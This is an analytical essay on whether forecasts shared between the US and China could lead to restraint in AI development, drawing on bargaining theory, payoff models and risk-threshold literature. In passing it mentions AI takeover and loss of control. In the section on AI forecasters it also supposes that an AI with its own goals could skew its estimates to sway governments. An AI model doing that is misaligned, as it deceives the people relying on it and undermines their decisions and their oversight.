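# Whether shared AI forecasts and risk assessments would bring rival states to agree

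## What a shared AI forecast is and what it is meant to change

A shared AI forecast is a forecast or risk assessment that two or more rival governments accept as a basis for their decisions. The main rivals in AI are the United States and China, and the decisions concern restraint, meaning any agreed limit on developing or deploying AI, from a duty to test new systems to a complete halt. Some researchers hope that the two governments would agree to such a limit if they both trusted an accurate forecast of where AI is heading. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget and Dennis (2024) draw on climate change to argue that a shared, science-based picture of reality is an important first step toward collective action. As early diplomatic steps, the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the United States and China agreed in May 2026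 to hold talks.

In one version of this hope, an AI system makes the forecast. In a 2024 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the host Rob Wiblin suggested to the researcher Carl Shulman that a model whose answers the United States trusted would be very helpful in negotiations, and more helpful still if China trusted it too. A system limited to forecasting might suit this role. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such a system, built to make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, proposes it as a way to make AI safe, not as an aid to diplomacy.

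### From a report to an agreement

Suppose the US and Chinese governments receive the same report on the same day. The report gives a 50% chance that some laboratory will have an AI system that can do all AI research without human help by the end of 2029, and a 10% chance that building it with present methods ends in catastrophe for every country. For the two governments to agree on restraint, each must believe the report, know that the other believes it, judge the risk too high to take, prefer the same limit as the other, and expect the other to keep to it.

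Whether states believe a report depends on who wrote it and whether they can check it. If an AI system produced the figures, the country that is behind in AI has little ability to assess that system. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the leading country may refuse to hand over the trained model because the model gives it much of its bargaining power.

Both governments may be privately convinced by a shared report without knowing that the other is. If Washington suspects that Beijing has dismissed the report as an American ploy, it will expect Chinese work to continue and will have a reason to continue its own. The two governments need common knowledge, which means that each knows a fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two secret intelligence estimates don't create common knowledge even if they match exactly, but a report that both governments publicly endorse in each other's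 presence comes close. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI forecasting tools, relies on a similar effect, in which many people's access to similar analyses makes it harder for anyone to exploit what others do not know.

Both governments could read the report's one-in-ten figure correctly and still choose different policies, because they may differ on acceptable risk, the probability of disaster a government will bear for an expected gain. Acceptable risk is a value judgement, separate from the estimate of the probability. One government might refuse a risk of one in a hundred, while another might run a risk of one in ten for the sake of economic growth, or because it fears a rival's victory almost as much as the catastrophe.

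Two governments alarmed about AI can still want different limits. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre, says that "shared anxiety is not a policy" and that the harder task is deciding which systems deserve extra scrutiny, although a rough consensus is forming around compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a system. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on this gap. A freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead, while a somewhat higher ceiling would give China time to catch up.

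*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a pause between the United States and China, finds that a lower risk of catastrophe raises both countries' payoffs, but that each still has an incentive to break the pause by advancing in secret. Because of this incentive, a key aim of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is to assure every party that the others run no secret projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states might not accept monitoring even where inspectors could verify an agreement.

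Since all five conditions must hold, moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. But the conditions are probably not independent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments with a stronger belief in large-scale AI risk will attach less importance to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. On that assumption, a frightening enough forecast would both inform governments and make them less demanding about the terms of an agreement.

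### What different forecasts can settle

The imagined report combines two estimates. The date is a capability forecast, an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do and by when. The one-in-ten figure is a risk assessment, an estimate of how likely and how severe the harms are. A government deciding whether to sign also needs a conditional forecast of how far the danger would fall if it signed, how much a state could then gain by cheating, and how soon the others would find out.

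Conditional forecasts are the hardest of these to check. Forethought similarly distinguishes tools that estimate what will probably happen from tools that compare one action with another. Forecasters can build a track record by scoring ordinary predictions as the questions resolve, but nobody can tell before 2030 whether a scenario about 2030 was informative. Some conditional forecasts can never be checked. If the two governments do not sign an agreement, no one will learn whether a forecast of its effects was right.

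The order in which a government receives the estimates also matters, because a capability forecast without a risk assessment supports speeding up AI development as much as it supports stopping it.

Forecasts can help settle disagreements about facts. If American analysts expect the research system in 2029 and Chinese analysts expect it in 2040, evidence can in principle bring them to agree. But if both expect it in 2029 and each wants its own side to own it, their interests conflict, and a better forecast would not change that. In practice, disagreements often involve both facts and interests. A minister who argues that the country cannot stop because its rival never would is defending an interest with a factual claim that may be false. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman observed that disputes that look like pure conflicts of value regularly include false empirical claims, and recalled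 the old argument that a profession should bar women because women did not want to enter it. Better information may therefore reduce some apparent conflicts of interest between governments, though nobody can say in advance which.

Governments can also pursue agreement on facts alone. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the new talks to seek a common understanding of a short list of dangers and leave out bargaining over limits.

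### Why states miss bargains that both would prefer

Research on war offers a well-developed account of how calculating governments can fail to reach an agreement that would suit them both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight at all, since war is costly and there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can go to war for an even chance of taking the whole sum, at a cost of $20 to each. War is then worth $30 to each state (half of $100, less $20), and every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting. But if each state is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

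Like a war, an AI race costs both sides money and puts them in danger, when both might have kept roughly the same standing without it. To that extent, Fearon's three explanations for war also apply to an AI race. They are that states have private information and a motive to misstate it, that they cannot credibly commit to keeping an agreement, and that the stakes cannot be divided.

A forecast has most to offer when states disagree because of private information. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so if their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other does not. States could resolve the difference by sharing what they know, but they have reasons not to. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese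 chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians by announcing that its army was good, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. In July 1914, German leaders dismissed Russia's warnings that it would fight as bluster.

A forecaster with no stake in the dispute could avoid part of this problem, since its figures would not be a bluff. It could also help when analysts have the same data and disagree only because the question is hard. Fearon sets that case aside as a limit on reasoning. But the forecaster would need access to both states' secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do, partly so that each can judge whether the other is close to something dangerous.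 A forecast of AI capabilities would also leave out a government's resolve. In Fearon's model, two states can agree completely about their relative power and still fight because one misjudges what losses the other is willing to bear.

A commitment problem arises when a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Repeated play often sustains cooperation in such games, but it does not help here because whoever is cheated once may be dead before the next round. A forecast would not help either, because each gunslinger already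 fully understands the situation, and a reliable prediction that the other will keep the peace would only make it safer to shoot him.

In an assurance game, by contrast, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect if it does not. The same prediction would then make itself true, provided that it was common knowledge. Fearon thinks a few states should easily be able to settle on cooperation in such a game by communicating, although the strategist Thomas Schelling had worried that mutual fear of surprise attack could undo it. The effect of a shared forecast therefore depends a good deal on which game an AI race resembles. A risk assessment might change which game that is, because a government that comes to expect disaster even from winning has less reason to race against a rival that holds back.

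Shifts in power create another commitment problem, which can be worst when the facts are clear. An example with round numbers illustrates Fearon's model of a declining state and a rising one. Holding everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, and each later period counts for nine-tenths of the one before, so holding it permanently is worth 10. The declining state would win a war today with 60 per cent probability but next period with only 20 per cent, and fighting subtracts 1 from its payoff. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, the most its rival can concede now is the whole stake for the present period, worth 1. After that, the stronger rival will leave it only a tenth of the stake each period, just enough that it would gain nothing by fighting. Those later shares are worth 0.9 today. Waiting is thus worth at most 1.9, so the declining state attacks. Both sides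 would have done better than war if the declining state had kept 55 per cent permanently, but nothing would hold the rising state to that division. Fearon writes that preventive war happens here "despite (and in fact partially because of)" agreement about relative power. A commentary on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, applies similar reasoning to AI and warns that a country falling behind during the race would have a strong incentive to attack the leader.

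Fearon has less confidence in indivisible stakes as an explanation for war. States can usually compromise by paying each other, linking one issue to another or taking turns, although some stakes can go to only one side, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. AI might be hard to share if it gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A shared forecast could help if governments were wrong to believe it would. If they were right, the forecast would confirm their belief, and they would still have to find a way to divide the advantage, perhaps by acquiring the technology at the same time, as the Lawfare commentary suggests.

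Removing one of these obstacles makes agreement more likely but does not guarantee it. The obstacles also don't make conflict certain. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in any single case is partly a matter of chance. Different obstacles seem to need different remedies. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better to address failures of information, and capping their growth to address shifts in power. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) divides AI tools in a similar way. Trusted forecasters could help align rival parties' expectations, while separate systems would search for acceptable deals and verify that the parties kept them.

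### Four positions on the hope

Those who hope that shared forecasts would bring agreement think powerful people take risks with AI mainly because they underestimate them. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), reckons that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the chance of an AI takeover. Others expect fully informed governments to go on disagreeing because they want different things; Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, sees "a fundamental misalignment among the main players". Some fear that an accurate forecast would give a government a new reason to hurry, by showing it how close powerful AI is or how far it has fallen behind. And some doubt that both governments would trust any forecaster, human or machine, because each would suspect the other of influencing the forecasts.

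## The case that shared forecasts would bring restraint

People who expect shared forecasts to bring restraint argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, would probably end in disaster for the winner as well as the loser. If so, even a government that cares only about its own survival has reason enough to hold back. It would race only if it was mistaken about how dangerous the technology is, how much it would gain by winning, or what its rival intends to do.

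States could plausibly misjudge both the danger of superintelligence and whether a rival is racing to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction and so underestimate the risk of losing control. It also finds that China does not yet appear determined to race, although many Americans describe the race as already under way.

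### Two states at three levels of danger

In a hypothetical example, two equally capable states can each race or hold back. Each values winning at 1, keeping the present situation unchanged at 0.7, losing at 0.4 and disaster at 0. Losing is worth 0.4 because each state has an enmity of 0.6. Enmity measures how much worse a state finds its rival's success than its own, from 0 if it is indifferent to 1 if the rival's success would be as bad as disaster. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone is sure to win unless disaster strikes.

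Suppose first that any race carries a 10% chance of disaster. If both states race, each can expect 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4) = 0.63, less than the 0.7 each would get if both held back. If only one races, it can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and its rival can expect 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.9 against 0.7) or races (0.63 against 0.36). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it would remain one even if both states had an accurate forecast of the 10% risk.

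If the risk is 40%, racing alone is worth 0.6, less than the status quo's 0.7, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will do the same. A state that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and holding back is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk passes 30%, the point at which racing alone is worth exactly as much as the status quo.

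A second racer would probably add to the danger, since competition leaves both sides less time for safety work. Without that added danger, raising the risk further would not make restraint the better response to a racing rival. If one racer brings a 40% chance of disaster and two bring 70%, joining a race is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while standing aside is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other.

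| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | One races alone (racer / other) | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in any race | 0.70 each | 0.90 / 0.36 | 0.63 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% in any race | 0.70 each | 0.60 / 0.24 | 0.42 each | Assurance game |
| 40% with one racer, 70% with two | 0.70 each | 0.60 / 0.24 | 0.21 each | Restraint always best |

If both governments believe the risk is 10% when it is really 40%, a shared forecast could do a great deal of good, but only if it is common knowledge. With a 40% risk in any race, a state does better by holding back only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will too. Suppose both governments privately learn the true figure, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other still believes the risk is 10%. A government that believes this will race, so each puts the chance of the other's restraint at no more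 than 50%. That is below the 64% threshold, so both race.

A rival's doubts can have the same effect. Washington may be certain that Beijing accepts the 40% figure. But if it knows that Beijing sees only a 50% chance that Washington accepts it, Washington will expect Beijing to race, and will race too. Publicly endorsing the forecast could remove both kinds of doubt. A more alarming forecast would also reduce the trust needed. If any race carried a 60% risk, each state would need to be only 29% confident that the other would hold back.

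### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice in a fuller model, in which a front-runner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest, so if both pause, one can still reach superintelligence safely. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which at least 38% put the chance of disasters on this scale at 10% or more.

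A safe win is worth 1 in the model, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W plays the part of enmity. An uncontrolled system costs both states C, which can be greater than 1, so a state may regard disaster as far worse than its rival's victory. If both make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When the two are level, P is 50%. If σ is 0.1, a state that races while its equal pauses wins 82% of the time, which is the temptation that a pause has to overcome.

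A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1,

with P now standing for that state's own chance of winning. For two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds come to about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both race. Between the two thresholds they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless of the other. A cost of 1.6 means that the step down from defeat to disaster is 1.6 times as large as the step from victory to defeat. A government that fears extinction more than subjection to a rival could well hold such a view.

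Unequal states may respond differently to the same danger. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. When C is 2.5, a forecast that convinced both governments equally would restrain only the leader.

Lower enmity makes a pause easier. With W at 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, and doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. This second result counts against the hope that shared forecasts would bring restraint, because a capability forecast that removed doubts about whether superintelligence can be built would raise the thresholds again.

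The model also assumes that both states know C, so it cannot show what happens when a forecast changes their beliefs about it. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about C to later work. They accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but argue that governments increasingly see the danger. Their evidence includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit, the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This is evidence that governments are worried, but much weaker evidence that any of them would give up a lead. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, separates the question of whether the conditions for a pause can hold from the question of whether they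 hold now.

### Why winning might not be worth it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing are reasons to stop. Advocates of an American race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know this. But one system could overpower every rival, including rivals with advanced AI, only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave the least time to learn how to control it. If its abilities grew slowly, other states would keep up and no one would gain a decisive advantage. A forecast of either fast or slow growth would therefore weaken the case for racing.

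They add that rivals who saw a decisive advantage coming might go to war to prevent it, and that whoever controlled the system could overthrow the winner's own government. They conclude that the contest is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, while a state that races alone gets only 2.

The argument does not require states to care about humanity as a whole. Katzke and Futerman contrast it with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind by igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test. But the argument does depend on trust. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system,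 leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. A forecast could reverse the decision by showing that the risk of losing control is above 20%, and so could an agreement that cut the chance of China going ahead to below 10%.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a prisoner's dilemma and changes one payoff at a time until it becomes the assurance game. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that at least matches the most competent people in every mental task. At the start, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a race between both sides 2, and being left behind 0, though only the order of these numbers matters.

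They first lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because such a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Making AI do what its users intend would prevent a takeover by the AI, but would not prevent people from misusing it or rivals from starting a preventive war. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not allow domination and rivals can steal the leader's models. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the remaining risks.

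Before this last change, racing alone and mutual restraint both have a payoff of 3, and only the expected benefits of cooperation break the tie. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made the case more directly by reducing a lone racer's payoff to reflect the danger it faces, but they never do. In the two-state example above, that danger is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing can keep good forecasts from being useful. Following a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, they compare how capable a developer's AI has become with how capable an AI the developer can handle safely. A warning that the AI is about to exceed that safe level is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. On this view, a forecast helps only if some capacity for restraint already exists. Still, they think cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading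 nations come to understand the risks.

### How two governments could come to agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason correctly must hold the same estimate of a probability if they share a prior and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. A prior is the probability a person gives before seeing any private evidence.

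Suppose American and Chinese analysts both start with a 50% probability that a new AI system is dangerous. The Americans run a test that is right 80% of the time, and it indicates danger, so they move to 80%. The Chinese run an independent test that is right 60% of the time, and it indicates safety, so they move to 40%. If the two sides exchange these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is without either handing over its test. The American test gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of danger, and the Chinese test gives 3 to 2 against. Multiplying them gives 8 to 3 in favour, so both sides arrive at 73%.

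The proof of the general result uses an average over all the situations that the two sides' common knowledge leaves open. The American estimate is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every one of these situations, and must therefore equal the average probability of danger across them. The same is true of the Chinese estimate. Since both sides began with the same prior, the two averages are equal, so the estimates must match.

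Both premises are hard to meet. If the Chinese analysts had started at 10%, all the evidence together would bring them only to 23%, and the two sides could go on disagreeing even though each knew the other's view. The theorem also concerns what people really believe, and governments have reasons to misstate their beliefs, as Fearon observed of states on the brink of war. A trusted forecaster could replace the exchange of figures between governments, but it could not give them the same prior.

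In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas argued that officials facing a complex new problem often do not know what their country's interests are. They turn to experts, who explain what the country stands to lose and which policies might help. Haas was interested in experts who belong to an epistemic community, a network of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. He argued that if the same community advises several governments, those governments may come to see their interests in compatible ways. The change lasts longer, in his account, when members of the community take posts in ministries. Haas had earlier studied the plan to clean up the Mediterranean and found that the governments in which ecologists gained influence became its strongest supporters.

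For Haas, knowledge can change what a government wants as well as what it expects. A minister who thinks the national interest lies in building superintelligence first might come to think it lies in preventing anyone from losing control of it. But AI researchers lack the broad agreement that Haas's experts had. In a 2023 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 40% of respondents thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The shared policy goal that makes an expert community effective could also lead a suspicious government to treat the community's findings as advocacy.

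### Handing the forecasts to an AI

An AI system might avoid some of these difficulties. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security policy proposal, recommends training AI systems to predict events and to state probabilities even when these contradict popular opinion. Tests on many subjects would give each system a public track record. If systems from different organisations independently made similar forecasts, people would have more reason to trust those forecasts. Leaders could also ask the systems how much a policy would reduce the chance of catastrophe, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope would counter fatalism.

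They are discussing advice to a country's own leaders, in a chapter on competitiveness. But their point about independent systems extends to rivals. If a Chinese system and an American one produced similar warnings, neither government could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. Agreement between the systems would be weaker evidence if they had been trained on much the same text, since they could then share errors.

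In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that if an AI built a good record on questions with clear answers, people might also trust it on more controversial questions that nobody can yet check. In principle, developers could train it on history in chronological order, so that it learned everything up to 2015, predicted 2016, and then saw what happened. Predicting past events well would not guarantee accurate forecasts about superintelligence, which has no history to learn from. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that leaders may follow only the advice they find appealing.

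They think forecasts of the benefits could also encourage cooperation. If AI brings enormous wealth, a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources should be worth more to a state than a 20% chance of controlling everything, because the first 20% meets its most important needs. Rivals who understood this could agree to divide the gains, but they would need to do so before they knew who was going to win, since a state that knew it would win would have no reason to share.

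LawZero's non-agentic forecaster is meant to have no goals of its own. It follows a design called Scientist AI, which LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data. Another answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to those with better evidence. When several theories fit, the answer should reflect the uncertainty between them. Bengio and colleagues intend the system mainly to speed up scientific research and to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. The design would also suit rival states, because an AI with goals could skew its estimates to influence their decisions. Each government would need audits to try to confirm that a system had no such goals.

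Even a perfectly honest forecaster would have trouble predicting whether a government's rival will race, which is one of the questions governments most want answered. In an assurance game, a trusted public forecast is self-fulfilling whether it predicts a race or restraint, so the forecaster can't choose between the two on accuracy alone. It could instead estimate the danger if both states raced and the danger if neither did, and leave the choice to the governments.

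## The case that states differ over interests and acceptable risk

A forecast that both governments fully accept gives them the odds of each outcome, but not how much each government values it. The two states in the earlier game had equal chances of winning and identical values. Among real rivals, one is usually ahead, and one is usually more content with the status quo.

### One forecast, different choices

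As in the earlier game, winning is worth 1 to a state, disaster 0 and losing 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A lasting freeze on AI development, which leaves everyone in their present position, is worth r. If both states race, disaster strikes with probability p, and if it does not, the state wins with probability q. A race that avoids disaster is therefore worth q + (1 − q)(1 − e) on average, which simplifies to 1 − e(1 − q). The state prefers mutual restraint when

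(1 − p)(1 − e(1 − q)) < r.

Solving for p gives the highest risk the state will bear, which is its acceptable risk:

p* = 1 − r / (1 − e(1 − q)).

Two states can disagree about a freeze without either being mistaken about the facts. Suppose both agree that p is 10% and both have an enmity of 0.5. State A is ahead, with a 70% chance of winning, and is fairly content, so it values the freeze at 0.8. A race is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 to A, so it prefers the freeze and would race only if the risk were below about 6%. State B has a 30% chance of winning and values the freeze at 0.5, the same as losing, perhaps because a freeze would lock in a position it resents. A race is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 to B, so it prefers to race and would do so until the risk passed about 23%.

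A contented state may also refuse a freeze if it is confident enough of winning the race. A leader that values the freeze at 0.8 but has a 90% chance of winning gets 0.855 from racing and would accept a risk of up to about 16%.

| State | Chance of winning (q) | Worth of a freeze (r) | Worth of a race at 10% risk | Highest risk it accepts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.765 | 6% | Restraint |
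| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.585 | 23% | Race |
| Confident leader | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.855 | 16% | Race |

Forecasters could estimate the odds of winning as well as the odds of disaster, but that would not help these two states. If both learned that A's chance of winning was 90%, B's tolerance for the risk of disaster would fall from 23% to 9%, and B would narrowly prefer the freeze. But A would then be confident of winning and would refuse it. At a 10% risk of disaster, A wants the freeze only if its chance of winning is below 78%, and B wants it only if A's chance is above 89%, so no shared estimate of that chance would make both want it.

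B accepts more risk when it has a real chance of winning, which fits a result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. In that model, a laggard that is far behind does not pursue a risky technology, while a capable laggard facing a bitter rival neglects safety to try to take the lead.

People who give similar odds of an AI catastrophe already act differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10–25%. Bengio later signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, while Anthropic builds some of the most capable systems in the world. The two men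 may have different values, but they could also have different beliefs about whether other developers would stop.

### Acceptable risk as a value judgement

Safety regulators have long had to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys the limits that several industries use. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but that estimate doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. According to Koessler and colleagues, whoever sets such a limit has to decide how to weigh harms against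 benefits, how much to spend on reducing the risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. These decisions depend on judgments about questions such as what a human life is worth and how much future generations count.

Even if both governments accepted the same risk limit, they would still have to define what it covered. US regulators of rocket launches used to cap the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast at 30 in a million each, and later replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million. US nuclear rules cover risks to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the wider population within 50 miles. For AI, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which harms to count, over how many years, and whether deaths in third countries matter as much as deaths at home.

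States would also need to measure risk from the same baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that mature safety industries judge the total risk that remains after safeguards, while many AI developers judge marginal risk, the amount a system adds to a chosen baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. States could reason in the same way. If one national programme carried an 8% chance of disaster and a second raised it to 10%, each government could accept the 10% figure and still hold itself responsible for only two points. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can grow unnoticed when everyone measures from a rising baseline.

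AI developers have mostly avoided stating how much risk they accept. They set capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a system can do certain things, without specifying how likely or severe a harm would have to be to be unacceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework referred to "acceptable" risk without defining it.

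Governments have hardly been more precise. The US standards agency NIST advises companies to define their own "risk tolerances" but, as Koessler and colleagues note, gives them little guidance on how to do it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union, including the United States but not China, said they intended to identify thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that definitions of intolerable risk were still largely qualitative. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have published a figure for the risk it would accept from frontier AI.

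China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country should lead the world in AI by 2030, and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in 2021 that America "must win the AI competition". These documents place a high value on winning, but they don't show what chance of disaster either country would accept to win.

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should set their risk limits in advance, so that they cannot persuade themselves afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. The same argument applies to governments awaiting a shared forecast. But a fixed limit also gives whoever estimates the risk a reason to keep the estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues recognise this danger in companies, and it would be at least as great between rival states.

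### What makes a state willing to gamble

Attitudes to risk can matter a great deal even when everyone agrees on the danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models a society that can use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. With these figures, which he chose only for illustration, the society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times average annual consumption, or roughly $250,000 against $40,000.

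The ratio climbs from six to ten sooner if people tire of extra consumption faster, which economists express as a higher coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, and the society stops after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, the tolerable risk is 2%. These societies agree about the technology and differ only in how much they value the extra consumption it offers. But if the danger is 2% a year, the critical ratio is five, which the United States has already passed, and all three societies should stop at once.

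Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption means more to them. By his formula, with a coefficient of 2 and a danger of 2% a year, anyone consuming less than about 86% of the American average would accept a risk that the average American refuses. A government that thinks its people have too little, or that its country ranks lower than it deserves, has a low r for the same reason. The formula does not show which governments these are, and a rich country that fears decline might value the future under a freeze less than a rising poor country does.

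Acceptable risk also depends on how much weight people give to the distant future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone will otherwise die of something. If people have 40 years left on average, and medicine developed by a superintelligence would give survivors 1,400, then launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If people discount each future year by 3%, the cut-off falls to about 44%. A government that also valued the lives of people not yet born would probably accept far less risk.

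On this view, a leader's own age could affect policy. If success would leave everyone with 60 years to live, a leader who would otherwise live for ten gains life expectancy from any gamble with less than an 83% chance of disaster, while a citizen with 50 years left gains only if the chance is below 17%. Age alone does not determine a person's view, however. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, replied on his blog that he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent".

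A state will also tolerate more risk if the harm falls mainly on others. The formula gives disaster a value of 0 for every state, which suits extinction but not a pandemic or financial collapse that one country expects to withstand. If A thought a disaster would still leave it with 0.4, its tolerance would rise from 6% to 11%, and at the agreed risk of 10% it would switch from restraint to racing.

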